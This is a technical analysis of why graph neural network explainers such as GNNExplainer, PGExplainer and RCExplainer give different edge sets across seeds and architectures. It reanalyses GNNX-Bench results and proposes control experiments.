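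To test the idea, the researchers compared GNNExplainer's masks with a rule that gives 1 to edges with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest. For a one-layer linear GNN, the mean cosine similarity was 0.998, with the learning rate raised to 0.5 to make sure that GNNExplainer converged. For a four-layer GNN that predicts how far a node is from an infected one, the similarity was 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if half of the edges had positive gradients, a mask that gave 1 to every edge would have a similarity of 0.71 with the rule.

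They also checked the assumption on real data by varying the weight of each edge between 1 and 0. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. All the datasets in GNNX-Bench's seed table are graph-classification tasks.

The effect of a restart depends on which way the gradient changes sign as an edge's weight goes from zero to full. If it changes once, from negative to positive, the GNN is least confident at some intermediate weight, and the prediction loss has a low point at each end. An edge that starts near 0.5 may then move to either end, depending on which side of the turning point it starts. If the gradient instead changes from positive to negative, the loss has a single low point in the middle, and the starting weight matters little. The first case was more common for most of the networks tested.

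The seed can therefore change the order among edges that all help, and it can affect whether an edge with a changing gradient ends up high or low. The study did not rerun GNNExplainer from different seeds, so it is unknown how often the second effect occurs. On graph-classification data, the masks resembled the sign rule, perhaps because GNNExplainer still keeps edges whose gradient is positive at full weight. If so, most of the variation between seeds may come from the order among helpful edges.

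### Randomness in trained explainers

PGExplainer's seed affects only the training of its scoring network. During training, an edge with score $w_e$ enters the graph with weight

$$\omega_e = \sigma\left(\frac{w_e + \log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew each time, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. After training, the method drops the noise and ranks edges by $w_e$. Two PGExplainers disagree only because their training led to different scoring rules.

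Interchangeable edges cause less trouble for PGExplainer than for GNNExplainer. Corresponding bonds in two equivalent nitro groups have the same vectors at their ends, so PGExplainer scores them equally whatever the seed. The independence assumption that Agarwal and colleagues describe also prevents it from learning a rule such as "this group or that one, but not both". GNNExplainer gives the two bonds different random starting weights, so it may select a different one on each run.

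In practice, a user of PGExplainer sees the effect of the seed only after training it again.

### The three-seed scores

The table shows the range of overlaps across the three pairs of runs in Kosan and colleagues' seed test, next to the chance levels calculated earlier.

| Dataset | Chance level | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
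| Mutag | 0.34 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.36–0.72 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.71–0.75 |
| NCI1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Proteins | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.85–0.91 |
| IMDB-B | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.32 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.70–0.75 |

GNNExplainer's overlap averages 0.46 over the six datasets, close to the reported "around 0.5", but the scores range from 0.18 to 0.80.

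GNNExplainer's scores rank the datasets in the same order as the chance levels do, so part of the range in scores reflects the size of the graphs. After Kuncheva's correction for chance, GNNExplainer is about equally stable on Mutag, Mutagenicity and NCI1, with scores of 0.44 to 0.46. AIDS still has the highest score and IMDB-B the lowest, while Proteins, at 0.35, is between IMDB-B and those three.

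Kosan's team call RCExplainer the most robust method, and on AIDS, Mutag and Proteins it has the highest overlap for every pair of seeds. On Mutagenicity, however, CF² and TAGExplainer both score higher than RCExplainer for every pair. GNNExplainer is the least stable method on five datasets, but on Mutag PGExplainer is less stable.

The most surprising result in the table is that on Mutagenicity, restarts of CF² agree at 0.77 and those of GNNExplainer at only about 0.47. Both methods run a new optimisation for each graph, and with CF²'s counterfactual term switched off they pursue similar goals. So this approach doesn't necessarily produce overlaps as low as GNNExplainer's. The two implementations come from different repositories, so the cause could be the starting mask, the penalties or the number of steps. The benchmark did not vary these settings one at a time.

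GNNExplainer's scores fit the earlier inference that it barely ranks the helpful edges. If every run agreed on a pool of helpful edges and then picked ten of them at random, the reported overlap would correspond to a pool of about 16 of the 31 bonds on Mutagenicity, 16 of 32 on NCI1, and 32 of 97 edges on IMDB-B. These are plausible numbers of edges with a positive gradient.

On Mutagenicity, the pairwise overlaps fit at least two patterns equally well. The runs might draw their bonds from a pool of 16, or every run might return the same five or six bonds and fill the remaining places at random from the rest of the molecule. Counting the bonds that appear in all three existing explanations could help distinguish these patterns. There should be about four if the runs draw from a pool of 16, and nearly six if they share a fixed core. The benchmark's table can't show which pattern is right because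 it reports only pairwise overlaps.

### Counterfactual explainers

The benchmark repeated the test with three counterfactual explainers and measured the overlap between the edited graphs:

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.96–0.98 | 0.89–0.90 | Out of memory |
| Proteins | 0.90–0.95 | No shared cases | Out of memory |
| Mutag | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53–0.55 |
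| IMDB-B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.27–0.28 |
| AIDS | 0.84–0.96 | 1.00 (one pair) | 0.19–0.20 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 0.99 | 0.76–0.80 | Out of memory |

Edges that neither run touched raise these scores. For RCExplainer on AIDS, the effect is large enough that two runs can score high while mostly choosing different bonds. RCExplainer deleted exactly one bond from each molecule for which it found a counterfactual, and two of the three seed comparisons gave 0.84. Two runs that delete different bonds score 0.83 on a molecule with 12 bonds and 0.85 on one with 13. If the molecules were about that size, the runs almost never chose the same bond. If the molecules averaged ten bonds, the runs chose the same one in about one molecule out of five.

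Some of the high scores are also based on very few graphs, because a graph is compared only if both runs find a counterfactual for it. The Mutag test set has about 19 molecules, and CF² changed the label of only two or three of them, so its perfect score on Mutag is weak evidence of stability.

CLEAR generates different graphs from different seeds. Its overlaps of 0.19 to 0.55 are the lowest in the table, and the size of its explanations also varies. On IMDB-B, it made about 219 edits with one seed and about 181 with another. The overlap expected by chance is hard to calculate for CLEAR because it is unclear what the edit counts include. On AIDS, it made more than 160 edits per molecule, although an average molecule in that dataset has only about 115 pairs of atoms. The count may include both directions of each edge or extra nodes in the generated graph.

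### What three seeds can establish

Three seeds are enough to show that GNNExplainer is unstable on average. It draws a new random mask for every graph, so a comparison of two runs on Mutagenicity contains 4,337 restarts. That explains why the averages for the three pairs of runs differ by at most 0.01 on every dataset, and more seeds would hardly change them. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) also reran GNNExplainer and reports variation so large that there was no good way to choose one run over another.

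For trained explainers, three seeds provide much less evidence. Each seed produces one scoring network that explains every graph, so testing many graphs doesn't make up for having only three networks. On Mutag, TAGExplainer's overlaps were 0.36, 0.43 and 0.72. The second and third networks produced largely similar explanations, while the first network's differed from both. A fourth network's explanations might have resembled either set. The three pairs also aren't independent, since one unusual network lowers two of the three scores. Nerini and colleagues avoid this problem in their framework by generating separate pairs of explanations, so each run belongs to only one pair.

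Three runs are also too few to learn much about a single molecule. If it has two explanations and the explainer returns each half of the time, all three runs will return the same one a quarter of the time. If an explanation appears in 10% of runs, three runs will miss it 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Other studies often use more seeds. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work trained one GNN and tested explainers with ten seeds. Its own experiments also use ten seeds but train a new GNN for each, so the variation between runs reflects the model seed as well as the explainer seed.

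In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) present another kind of explainer, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to try out random ways of growing a subgraph. They reran it with different seeds on 20 graphs from each of four datasets and measured fidelity, which combines how well the explanation alone preserves the GNN's confidence with how much confidence changes when the explanation is removed. On MUTAG, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.005 to 0.017, for mean fidelities between 0.29 and 0.54. On BA-2Motif, a synthetic dataset with planted patterns, it reached 0.061.

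It is unclear how many seeds these figures are based on, since the appendix gives three in its text but five in its table captions. The main text also gives a standard deviation of 0.003 for a MUTAG setting where the table has 0.015, so the text and the tables may come from different versions of the experiment.

The discrepancy matters because a standard deviation from so few runs is very imprecise. If the results follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.015 from three seeds is compatible with a true value from 0.008 to 0.094. The same estimate from five seeds is compatible with a true value from 0.009 to 0.043. Verma and colleagues advise treating a value from three seeds as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They also treat a difference in fidelity between two methods as real only if it exceeds three times the combined standard deviation. GNNX-Bench's ranking of explainers lacks this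 sensible precaution.

Their figures can't be compared with the overlaps in GNNX-Bench, because they describe how the quality scores vary, not which edges change. Fidelity could stay within 0.02 from seed to seed whether the search finds the same subgraph every time or different subgraphs of about the same quality.

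## Whether different explanations can be equally good

If a prediction has several valid explanations, an explainer can return different edges on every run without any loss of quality. Suppose a molecule has 31 bonds. Three of them attach and form a nitro group, and three others form an epoxide, a ring of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom. A GNN predicts "mutagenic" if either group is complete. Its probability for "mutagenic" is $\sigma(6\max(n,p)-3)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $n$ is 1 if all three bonds of the nitro group are present and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is defined the same way for the epoxide.

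| Input to the GNN | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|
| Whole molecule | 0.95 |
| Nitro group alone | 0.95 |
| Epoxide alone | 0.95 |
| Molecule without the nitro group | 0.95 |
| Molecule without the epoxide | 0.95 |
| Molecule without either group | 0.05 |

If one run returns the nitro group and the next returns the epoxide, the overlap is 0. Both explanations are sufficient, but neither is necessary, because removing either group alone leaves the prediction unchanged. Changing the prediction requires breaking both groups, which can be done in nine ways by deleting one bond from each.

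A complete explanation has to show that either a nitro group or an epoxide alone is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic". An edge set can't express this, because the set of all six bonds would also explain a GNN that predicts "mutagenic" only if both groups are present.

Some cases fall in between. For example, if the probability were $\sigma(4n+4p-3)$, it would be 0.99 with both groups, 0.73 with one and 0.05 with none. Either group alone would still be enough for the label, but removing one would greatly reduce the GNN's confidence. A test that uses only the label would give the same results for this GNN and the one in the table.

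### Sufficiency, necessity and retraining in GNNX-Bench

Kosan and colleagues begin their case for several explanations with sufficiency, which varied little between runs of GNNExplainer although many of the edges changed. But sufficiency is an average over graphs. Suppose two runs each preserve the label on 80 of 100 molecules. Both have a sufficiency of 0.80, whether they fail on the same 20 molecules or on two separate sets of 20. If the sets are separate, only one run succeeded on each of those 40 molecules, so the two explanations were not equally good for them.

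Kosan's team also measured necessity, the share of graphs whose prediction changes when one removes the explanation:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\Phi(G_i - G_{S,i}) \ne \Phi(G_i)\right]$$

They removed between one and ten edges. Necessity was low overall, rose as they removed more edges, and was lowest on Proteins and IMDB-B, which have the largest graphs. The example molecule would also show low necessity, since removing one group changes nothing. But so would an explainer that picked irrelevant edges, and the rise could occur because deleting more edges of any kind tends to do more damage. The team points out that the factual explainers weren't designed for necessity.

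The benchmark's counterfactual results roughly limit how common redundancy can be. In the example, no single deletion can flip the label. RCExplainer flipped roughly 60% of Mutagenicity test molecules by deleting one bond, so those molecules can't have two groups that are each enough for the label whatever else the molecule contains. On Proteins, AIDS and IMDB-B, RCExplainer found no such edge for most graphs, so redundancy could be more common there. The 60% is also a useful baseline for judging whether explanations are necessary. If removing ten-edge factual explanations flips fewer Mutagenicity molecules than removing one well-chosen bond does, redundancy doesn't fully explain the shortfall, and the factual explainers are probably missing bonds that matter.

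The last piece of evidence is the retraining experiment. Kosan's group divided the accuracy of $\Phi_R$, the GNN trained on the graphs without their explanations, by that of the original:

$$\text{Reproducibility}^- = \frac{\text{ACC}(\Phi_R)}{\text{ACC}(\Phi)}$$

For the main explainers, this ratio stayed close to 1 even with ten edges removed. With two equally common classes and an original accuracy of 0.87, guessing would give a ratio of 0.57, so the new GNNs clearly learned something from what remained. In the opposite experiment, the team trained new GNNs on the explanations alone. Accuracy usually rose with explanation size but rarely matched the original.

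The benchmark shows these results as curves and prints numbers only for SubgraphX, which was so slow that the team ran it only on test graphs. They call the explanation-only results unreliable. On Mutag, that ratio drops from 1.08 with four edges to 0.11 with five. The means and standard deviations in the Mutag row are exactly what ten runs would produce if each tested its GNN on a single molecule and scored it as right or wrong.

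### What a retrained network can show

Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contains both a nitro group and an epoxide, and the original GNN relies only on the nitro group. Removing the nitro groups changes all its "mutagenic" predictions. A new GNN trained on the remaining bonds relies on the epoxides and is just as accurate, so Reproducibility⁻ is 1. Only the original GNN's predictions on the altered molecules can show that it never used the epoxides.

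In GNNX-Bench, explanations have low necessity, and GNNs retrained without them still reach high accuracy. These results fit a GNN that uses several signals. They fit equally well if the GNN uses only one signal and the explainer missed it, because that signal stays in the graph for both the original and the retrained network. Removing random edges would help to decide between these possibilities, but the benchmark has no such baseline.

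Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, tested Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX on five datasets and compared them with a method that scores edges at random. They trained new GNNs on either the edges an explainer ranked highest or those it ranked lowest, and varied the share of edges they kept. If a GNN does well on a few of the lowest-ranked edges, the explainer has left out edges that predict the label. GNNExplainer performed about as well as random scores throughout.

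If GNNExplainer's edges predict the label no better than random ones, its runs may not be finding different but equally valid explanations. They may be equally good only in the sense that random selections are. Yet in GNNX-Bench, GNNExplainer was among the methods with the highest sufficiency. Both can be true because GNNExplainer searches for edges that make one fixed GNN give the right output. It can succeed by exploiting quirks of that network that a newly trained one won't share.

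Rezaei's group also argue that retraining can show that edges are predictive, but not that they aren't. If the new GNN generalises, the edges it trained on must have been predictive. If it doesn't, the cause may be poor optimisation or the unusual shape of the cut-down graphs. So when a GNN trained only on explanations fails to match the original accuracy, this is weak evidence that the explanations are incomplete. Successful training on the remaining edges is stronger evidence, though there are two complications.

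Atoms can remain in a graph after their bonds are removed. Removing ten bonds from an average AIDS molecule leaves six, which can touch at most 12 of its 16 atoms. If the other atoms stay in the graph, the GNN still receives their features and may predict the label from the types of atoms present, without using any bonds. Rezaei and colleagues found that isolated atoms artificially raised accuracy on MUTAG when few edges remained. Removing isolated nodes made no significant difference on synthetic graphs and Reddit discussions, whose nodes have no features.

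The other complication is that an explanation depends on the predicted label, so removing the explanation from a graph can leave a trace of that label. If an explainer cuts nitro groups out of molecules predicted to be mutagenic and ring bonds out of the rest, a new GNN can learn to predict the label from the type of cut. Rezaei's group noticed that selecting edges can create such patterns, so they tested the new GNNs on the original graphs. Kosan's team describe accurate predictions "on the residual graph", which suggests that their test graphs also had the explanations removed. In that case, part of the retained accuracy could come from recognising the cuts.

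### Redundant evidence and known answers

Synthetic graphs with a planted pattern allow an explanation to be compared with a known answer. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that this comparison can also fail, because the GNN may not use the pattern that determines the label. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls, two of which directly affect whether different explanations can be equally good.

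The first of these is redundant evidence. A GNN may need only part of the planted pattern to make its prediction. If any three of a pattern's six edges are enough, there are 20 smallest explanations, and some of them share no edges. Each correctly identifies edges that are enough for the prediction, but its overlap with the six-edge answer is only 0.5. It would be a mistake to penalise an explainer for leaving out the other three edges or for returning a different three after a restart.

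A GNN can also treat one class as the default. It might predict class 1 if a graph contains pattern B and class 0 otherwise, even if every graph of class 0 contains a planted pattern A. The GNN then doesn't use pattern A, so no explainer can discover that it does. Almost any set of edges without pattern B is sufficient for a class 0 prediction, and so is an empty graph. GNNX-Bench pools both classes in its sufficiency scores, so some of its many equally good explanations may be for predictions that need no evidence.

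Faber and colleagues still recommend synthetic benchmarks with known answers, designed to avoid the pitfalls, because they consider removing edges from real graphs an improper test. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes three such benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation. According to *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), most explanation benchmarks contain only one cause for each label. Benchmarks with one cause per label are useful for finding wrong explanations but can't show how an explainer handles two right ones.

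The same paper introduces MixMotif, a dataset that can be used to train a GNN with a known bias. A good explainer should reveal the bias, but PGExplainer gave much the same explanations for the biased GNN as for an unbiased one, and these explanations still matched the planted motifs. So an edge set can explain the data well even when it explains the network poorly.

Human judgement doesn't settle which explanation is better either. In one molecule from Mutag, RCExplainer changed the prediction by deleting one bond, while CF² deleted three and so removed the whole nitro group. RCExplainer's explanation is smaller, and so better by the usual measure, but the chemists whom Kosan's team consulted preferred CF²'s. They may have been judging the chemistry rather than the GNN. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark of GNN explanations, warns that when an explanation disagrees with human reasoning, one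 can't tell whether the explainer or the GNN is responsible.

### Whether sufficiency is too weak a test

Zhao's group objects that a GNN's output on unfamiliar subgraphs is unreliable, and this objection also applies to comparisons between runs. Suppose a GNN trained on IMDB-B labels every very small graph "action". Any ten edges would then be sufficient for every network it classifies as action, and no ten edges would be sufficient for a network it classifies as romance. If half of the predictions were "action", sufficiency would be 0.5 on every run, whichever edges the explainer returned. Constant sufficiency therefore means little unless the explanations also score higher than random edge sets of the same size.

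Results in GNNX-Bench hint that outputs on cut-out subgraphs are erratic. Sufficiency sometimes fell as explanations grew, for instance with PGExplainer on Mutag. The team explains that the effect of adding an edge depends on the edges already selected, so an explainer can add one that lowers sufficiency. That may be right, but such drops would also be expected if the GNN reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar graphs.

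Retraining avoids this problem by including cut-down graphs in the training data, but it means testing a different GNN. Some methods stay closer to the original. According to *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026), Robust Fidelity randomises edge removal and F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network for the test.

Their own results include a comparison of GNNExplainer with SubgraphX on Mutagenicity, using a GCN and explanations of equal size. They could not establish a difference in sufficiency. But in the test of necessity, removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the prediction more often than removing SubgraphX's, by 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 9.5). The comparison is exploratory, and it concerns two explainers rather than two runs of one. Still, it shows that a tie on sufficiency doesn't guarantee a tie on necessity.

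### Two meanings of removing an edge

That paper is mainly about an ambiguity in all such tests. Removing an edge can mean deleting it from the graph, so that the GNN recomputes everything that depends on it, such as the number of neighbours, or it can mean keeping the edge and blocking the message sent along it.

Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 6 and 0 from neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the GNN predicts "mutagenic" if the average exceeds 2.5. The full average is 4. If one deletes the edges to $b$ and $c$, the average is 6, so the edge to $a$ is sufficient. By symmetry, so is the edge to $b$, and the prediction has two alternative explanations. If one instead sets the messages from $b$ and $c$ to zero, the node still divides by three. The average is then 2, so the edge to $a$ is no longer sufficient and the prediction needs both edges. Whether the correct explanation is "$a$ or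 $b$" or "$a$ and $b$" therefore depends on whether removing an edge means deleting it or setting its message to zero.

Di Mauro and colleagues derive the difference in the first layer for GNNs that sum weighted messages. If $E$ is the set of edges, $U$ the set of removed ones, $\psi_{uv}$ the message from $u$ to $v$ and $c_{uv}$ its weight, the sum at node $v$ after deletion differs from the sum after silencing by

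$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}$$

The two kinds of removal differ only when deletion changes the weights of the remaining edges. In a GIN that sums unweighted messages, an edge's weight doesn't depend on the other edges, so both kinds give the same result. In a GCN, the default architecture in GNNX-Bench, the results can differ.

To see how much this matters in trained networks, Di Mauro's group trained 40 networks for each of 11 combinations of a dataset with a GCN or a recent version of GAT, and tested up to 50 graphs per network. They removed up to half of the edges in order of rank, by deletion or by silencing, and measured the change in the GNN's raw score for the predicted class. In seven of the 11 combinations, the same GNNExplainer rankings scored clearly differently under the two kinds of removal. In nine control combinations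 with a GIN, the two agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts.

The choice of output also matters. For a GCN on BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's edges had the larger effect under silencing when the researchers measured the raw score, and under deletion when they measured the probability. Two explanations that tie on one of these measures may differ on the others. Anyone who claims they are equally good has to specify the kind of removal and the output, and the claim would be more convincing if it held for several.

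### The experiment that would decide

To find out why an explainer's runs differ, one can test the parts of their edge sets on the original GNN:

1. Restart the explainer several times on each graph and save every edge set.
2. Score each set for sufficiency and necessity on that graph, using the GNN's confidence as well as its label, next to random sets of the same size.
3. Select the graphs on which the runs score about equally and better than random.
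4. On those graphs, test the edges that the runs share, the union of their edges, and the edges unique to each run. Keep each part alone, then remove it from the whole graph.

The possible causes predict different results:

| Test | Either of two motifs is enough | Shared core plus filler | Almost any edges will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the shared edges | Label usually changes | Label stays | Label stays |
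| Keep only one run's unique edges | Label stays | Label usually changes | Label stays |
| Remove the shared edges | Label stays | Label changes | Label stays |
| Remove the union | Label changes | Label changes | No more effect than random edges |

The first column assumes that each run found a different motif. With ten edges, a single run could return both three-bond groups of the example molecule, which would hide the redundancy, so the experiment should also use smaller edge sets. Random controls are essential for the union because two GNNExplainer runs on Mutagenicity together cover about 14 of 31 bonds, and deleting nearly half of a molecule's bonds may change its label regardless of which ones are deleted.

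Kosan and colleagues had three runs for every graph but report no test of the edges the runs shared, the union of their edges, or the edges unique to one run. Di Mauro and colleagues restarted GNNExplainer five times per graph and scored every ranking under both kinds of removal, but they averaged the scores over restarts and did not test shared and unique edges separately. The restarts often gave weakly correlated rankings, and in a separate pilot, 1,600 optimisation steps were not enough to establish that the rankings had settled. One would therefore have to check that each run had converged before interpreting two runs as two explanations.

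## Changing the message-passing architecture

A GCN and a GAT may get different explanations because they use different edges or because the explainer is noisy. The overlap between their explanations isn't enough by itself to tell these causes apart, but comparing it with the restart scores partly separates them.

### The same bonds in three networks

Acetic acid contains a carbon atom with three neighbours: an oxygen atom with no other neighbour, the oxygen atom of an OH group, and the carbon atom of a methyl group. In the first layer of a GCN, the message from neighbour $v$ to this atom $u$ gets the weight $1/\sqrt{|N(u)||N(v)|}$. In a GIN, every message gets the weight 1. A GAT learns its weights, which Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov write as

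$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{\exp\left(a^T[W h_u \oplus W h_v]\right)}{\sum_{v' \in N(u)} \exp\left(a^T[W h_u \oplus W h_{v'}]\right)}$$

where $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end, and the network learns both $a$ and $W$. Suppose the product in the exponent is 1 for a carbon atom and an oxygen atom, and 0 for any other pair. The three networks then weight the messages as follows:

| Neighbour | Its number of neighbours | GCN | GAT | GIN |
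|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen with no other neighbour | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Oxygen of the OH group | 2 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Methyl carbon | 4 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 1 |

The GCN weights the two oxygen atoms differently because one has more neighbours. If the only node feature is atom type, the GAT gives both atoms the same weight in its first layer.

Now suppose each network has to distinguish acids from ketones and alcohols. It adds up the weights of the oxygen messages at each carbon atom and predicts "acid" if any sum exceeds its threshold.

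| Input | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid | 0.99 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Ketone | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Alcohol | 0.35 | 0.48 | 1 |
| One carbon–oxygen bond of the acid, alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Threshold for "acid" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

All three networks classify these molecules perfectly. Either carbon–oxygen bond is enough for the GCN and the GAT, because deleting the other bonds raises the remaining bond's weight to 1, but the GIN needs both. A correct one-bond explanation of the GCN and a correct two-bond explanation of the GIN therefore overlap by only 0.5. If one blocked the other messages but kept the original weights, a single bond would no longer be enough for the GCN or the GAT either.

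Giving each network the other's explanation would show the difference directly. The GIN's two bonds are enough for the GCN to keep its prediction, but the GIN needs more than the GCN's single bond. Kosan and colleagues measured how much the factual explanations overlap, which is easier but reveals less about the networks.

### Overlaps between architectures

On most datasets, the four networks in the benchmark are about equally accurate. These are means over ten training runs:

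| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Mutag | 0.925 | 0.837 | 0.954 | 0.832 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.872 | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
| NCI1 | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.837 | 0.830 |
| Proteins | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.841 |
| IMDB-B | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.837 |

The next table compares ten-edge explanations of the GCN with those of the other networks. Each cell gives the overlap for the GAT, the GIN and GraphSAGE, in that order.

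| Dataset | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.81, 0.85, 0.87 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.81, 0.85, 0.81 |
| Mutag | 0.55, 0.57, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.62 | 0.57, 0.58, 0.69 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.64 | 0.47, 0.76, 0.54 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.43, 0.42, 0.43 | 0.52, 0.47, 0.54 | 0.63, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.24, 0.25, 0.32 | 0.56, 0.52, 0.46 |
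| NCI1 | 0.37, 0.38, 0.39 | 0.37, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.45, 0.17, 0.58 | 0.49, 0.53, 0.52 |
| Proteins | 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.22, 0.47, 0.38 | 0.45, 0.41, 0.18 | 0.37, 0.41, 0.42 |
| IMDB-B | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.48, 0.45, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.35, 0.47 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.26 |

Kosan's team conclude that the results depend strongly on the dataset, and that on five of the six datasets a single explainer is best for all three architectures. In the table, however, this second claim is true only for Mutagenicity and IMDB-B, where PGExplainer is always best. On NCI1, for instance, RCExplainer is best for the GAT and the GIN, but TAGExplainer is best for GraphSAGE.

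Networks with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual graphs. On Proteins, the GCN and the GAT each misclassify about 16% of the test graphs, so they could disagree on up to about 32% of them. Where they disagree, an explainer has to explain "enzyme" for one network and "not an enzyme" for the other. Comparing explanations only on graphs where both networks make the same prediction would remove this source of change. On AIDS, this restriction would hardly matter, since the GCN and the GAT disagree on at most about 0.4% of the test molecules.

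Averaged over all explainers and datasets, the overlap with the GCN is similar for the three other architectures, at 0.48 for the GAT, 0.49 for the GIN and 0.50 for GraphSAGE. The team believe the low overlaps come from differences in message aggregation, in which case one might expect some architectures to be closer to the GCN than others. The similar averages are only weak evidence against this explanation, because nobody has worked out how far apart the architectures should be. They fit just as well with a cause that all three comparisons share, such as training a new network.

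### How much a restart already explains

The table below gives the mean overlap between restarts on the same GCN (first number) and between architectures (second number), to show how much of the change a restart already accounts for. The means and the comparison are calculated from the benchmark's two tables; Kosan and colleagues don't report them.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer |
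|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.96 → 0.82 |
| Mutag | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.79 → 0.59 | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.59 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.69 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.27 | 0.72 → 0.51 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 0.60 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.39 | 0.72 → 0.40 | 0.79 → 0.51 |
| Proteins | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.35 | 0.88 → 0.40 |
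| IMDB-B | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.42 | 0.73 → 0.30 |

GNNExplainer's scores barely differ between changing the architecture and changing only the explainer seed. On Mutagenicity, the score drops from 0.47 to 0.43, or about 0.4 of the ten bonds, and on Proteins it does not drop. The architecture scores therefore mostly reflect seed noise and are not evidence that the four networks use different edges.

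These results also aren't evidence that the networks use the same edges. If the edges GNNExplainer selects depend mostly on its random start, a real change in the network may not affect the overlap. If the benchmark used the same explainer seed for every architecture, GNNExplainer may also have started from the same mask each time, which would raise the overlap between architectures and hide part of the change.

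GNNExplainer's overlap may not have been able to fall much further. Across architectures, GNNExplainer and CF² both have an overlap of 0.80 on AIDS, 0.28 on Proteins and 0.37 to 0.39 on NCI1. The two explainers come from different repositories and differ clearly in the restart test on NCI1, so their similar scores here are probably due to some property of the graphs. One possible cause is the number of small graphs, which leave an explainer little choice and would put the true chance level for AIDS well above 0.45.

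RCExplainer behaves very differently. Its overlap falls from 0.88 to 0.40 on Proteins (from about 9.4 shared edges to 5.7) and from 0.73 to 0.30 on IMDB-B. Restarts alone can't explain drops this large, so something about the new GNN must have changed the explanations.

The remaining possibilities are that the networks use different edges or that RCExplainer learned a different scoring rule from them. Its scoring network uses the node vectors that the GNN computes, and a new GNN computes new vectors, so the explainer has to relearn its rule even if the GNN relies on the same edges. TAGExplainer, which also scores edges from the GNN's vectors, has the largest drop, from 0.76 to 0.27 on Mutagenicity.

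On Mutag, PGExplainer's explanations agree more between architectures than between restarts on the same GCN, and so do TAGExplainer's. Changing the architecture shouldn't make explanations more alike, so these differences probably reflect the small number of trained explainers. The three architecture comparisons also use the same explanation of the GCN, so if it happens to be unusual, all three overlaps are too low.

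### The missing control

To separate the effect of the aggregation rule from that of the trained weights, one would train a second GCN from another model seed and explain that as well. There would then be three overlaps to compare:

1. The explainer restarts on the same GCN. Only the explainer's randomness can change the edges.
2. The explainer runs on a second GCN, trained from another model seed. The weights change too, but the aggregation rule doesn't.
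3. The explainer runs on a GAT. The aggregation rule changes as well.

For RCExplainer on Proteins, the first overlap is 0.88 and the third is about 0.40. If the second were also about 0.40, training a new network would account for the whole drop. If it were 0.85, most of the drop would come from changing the architecture.

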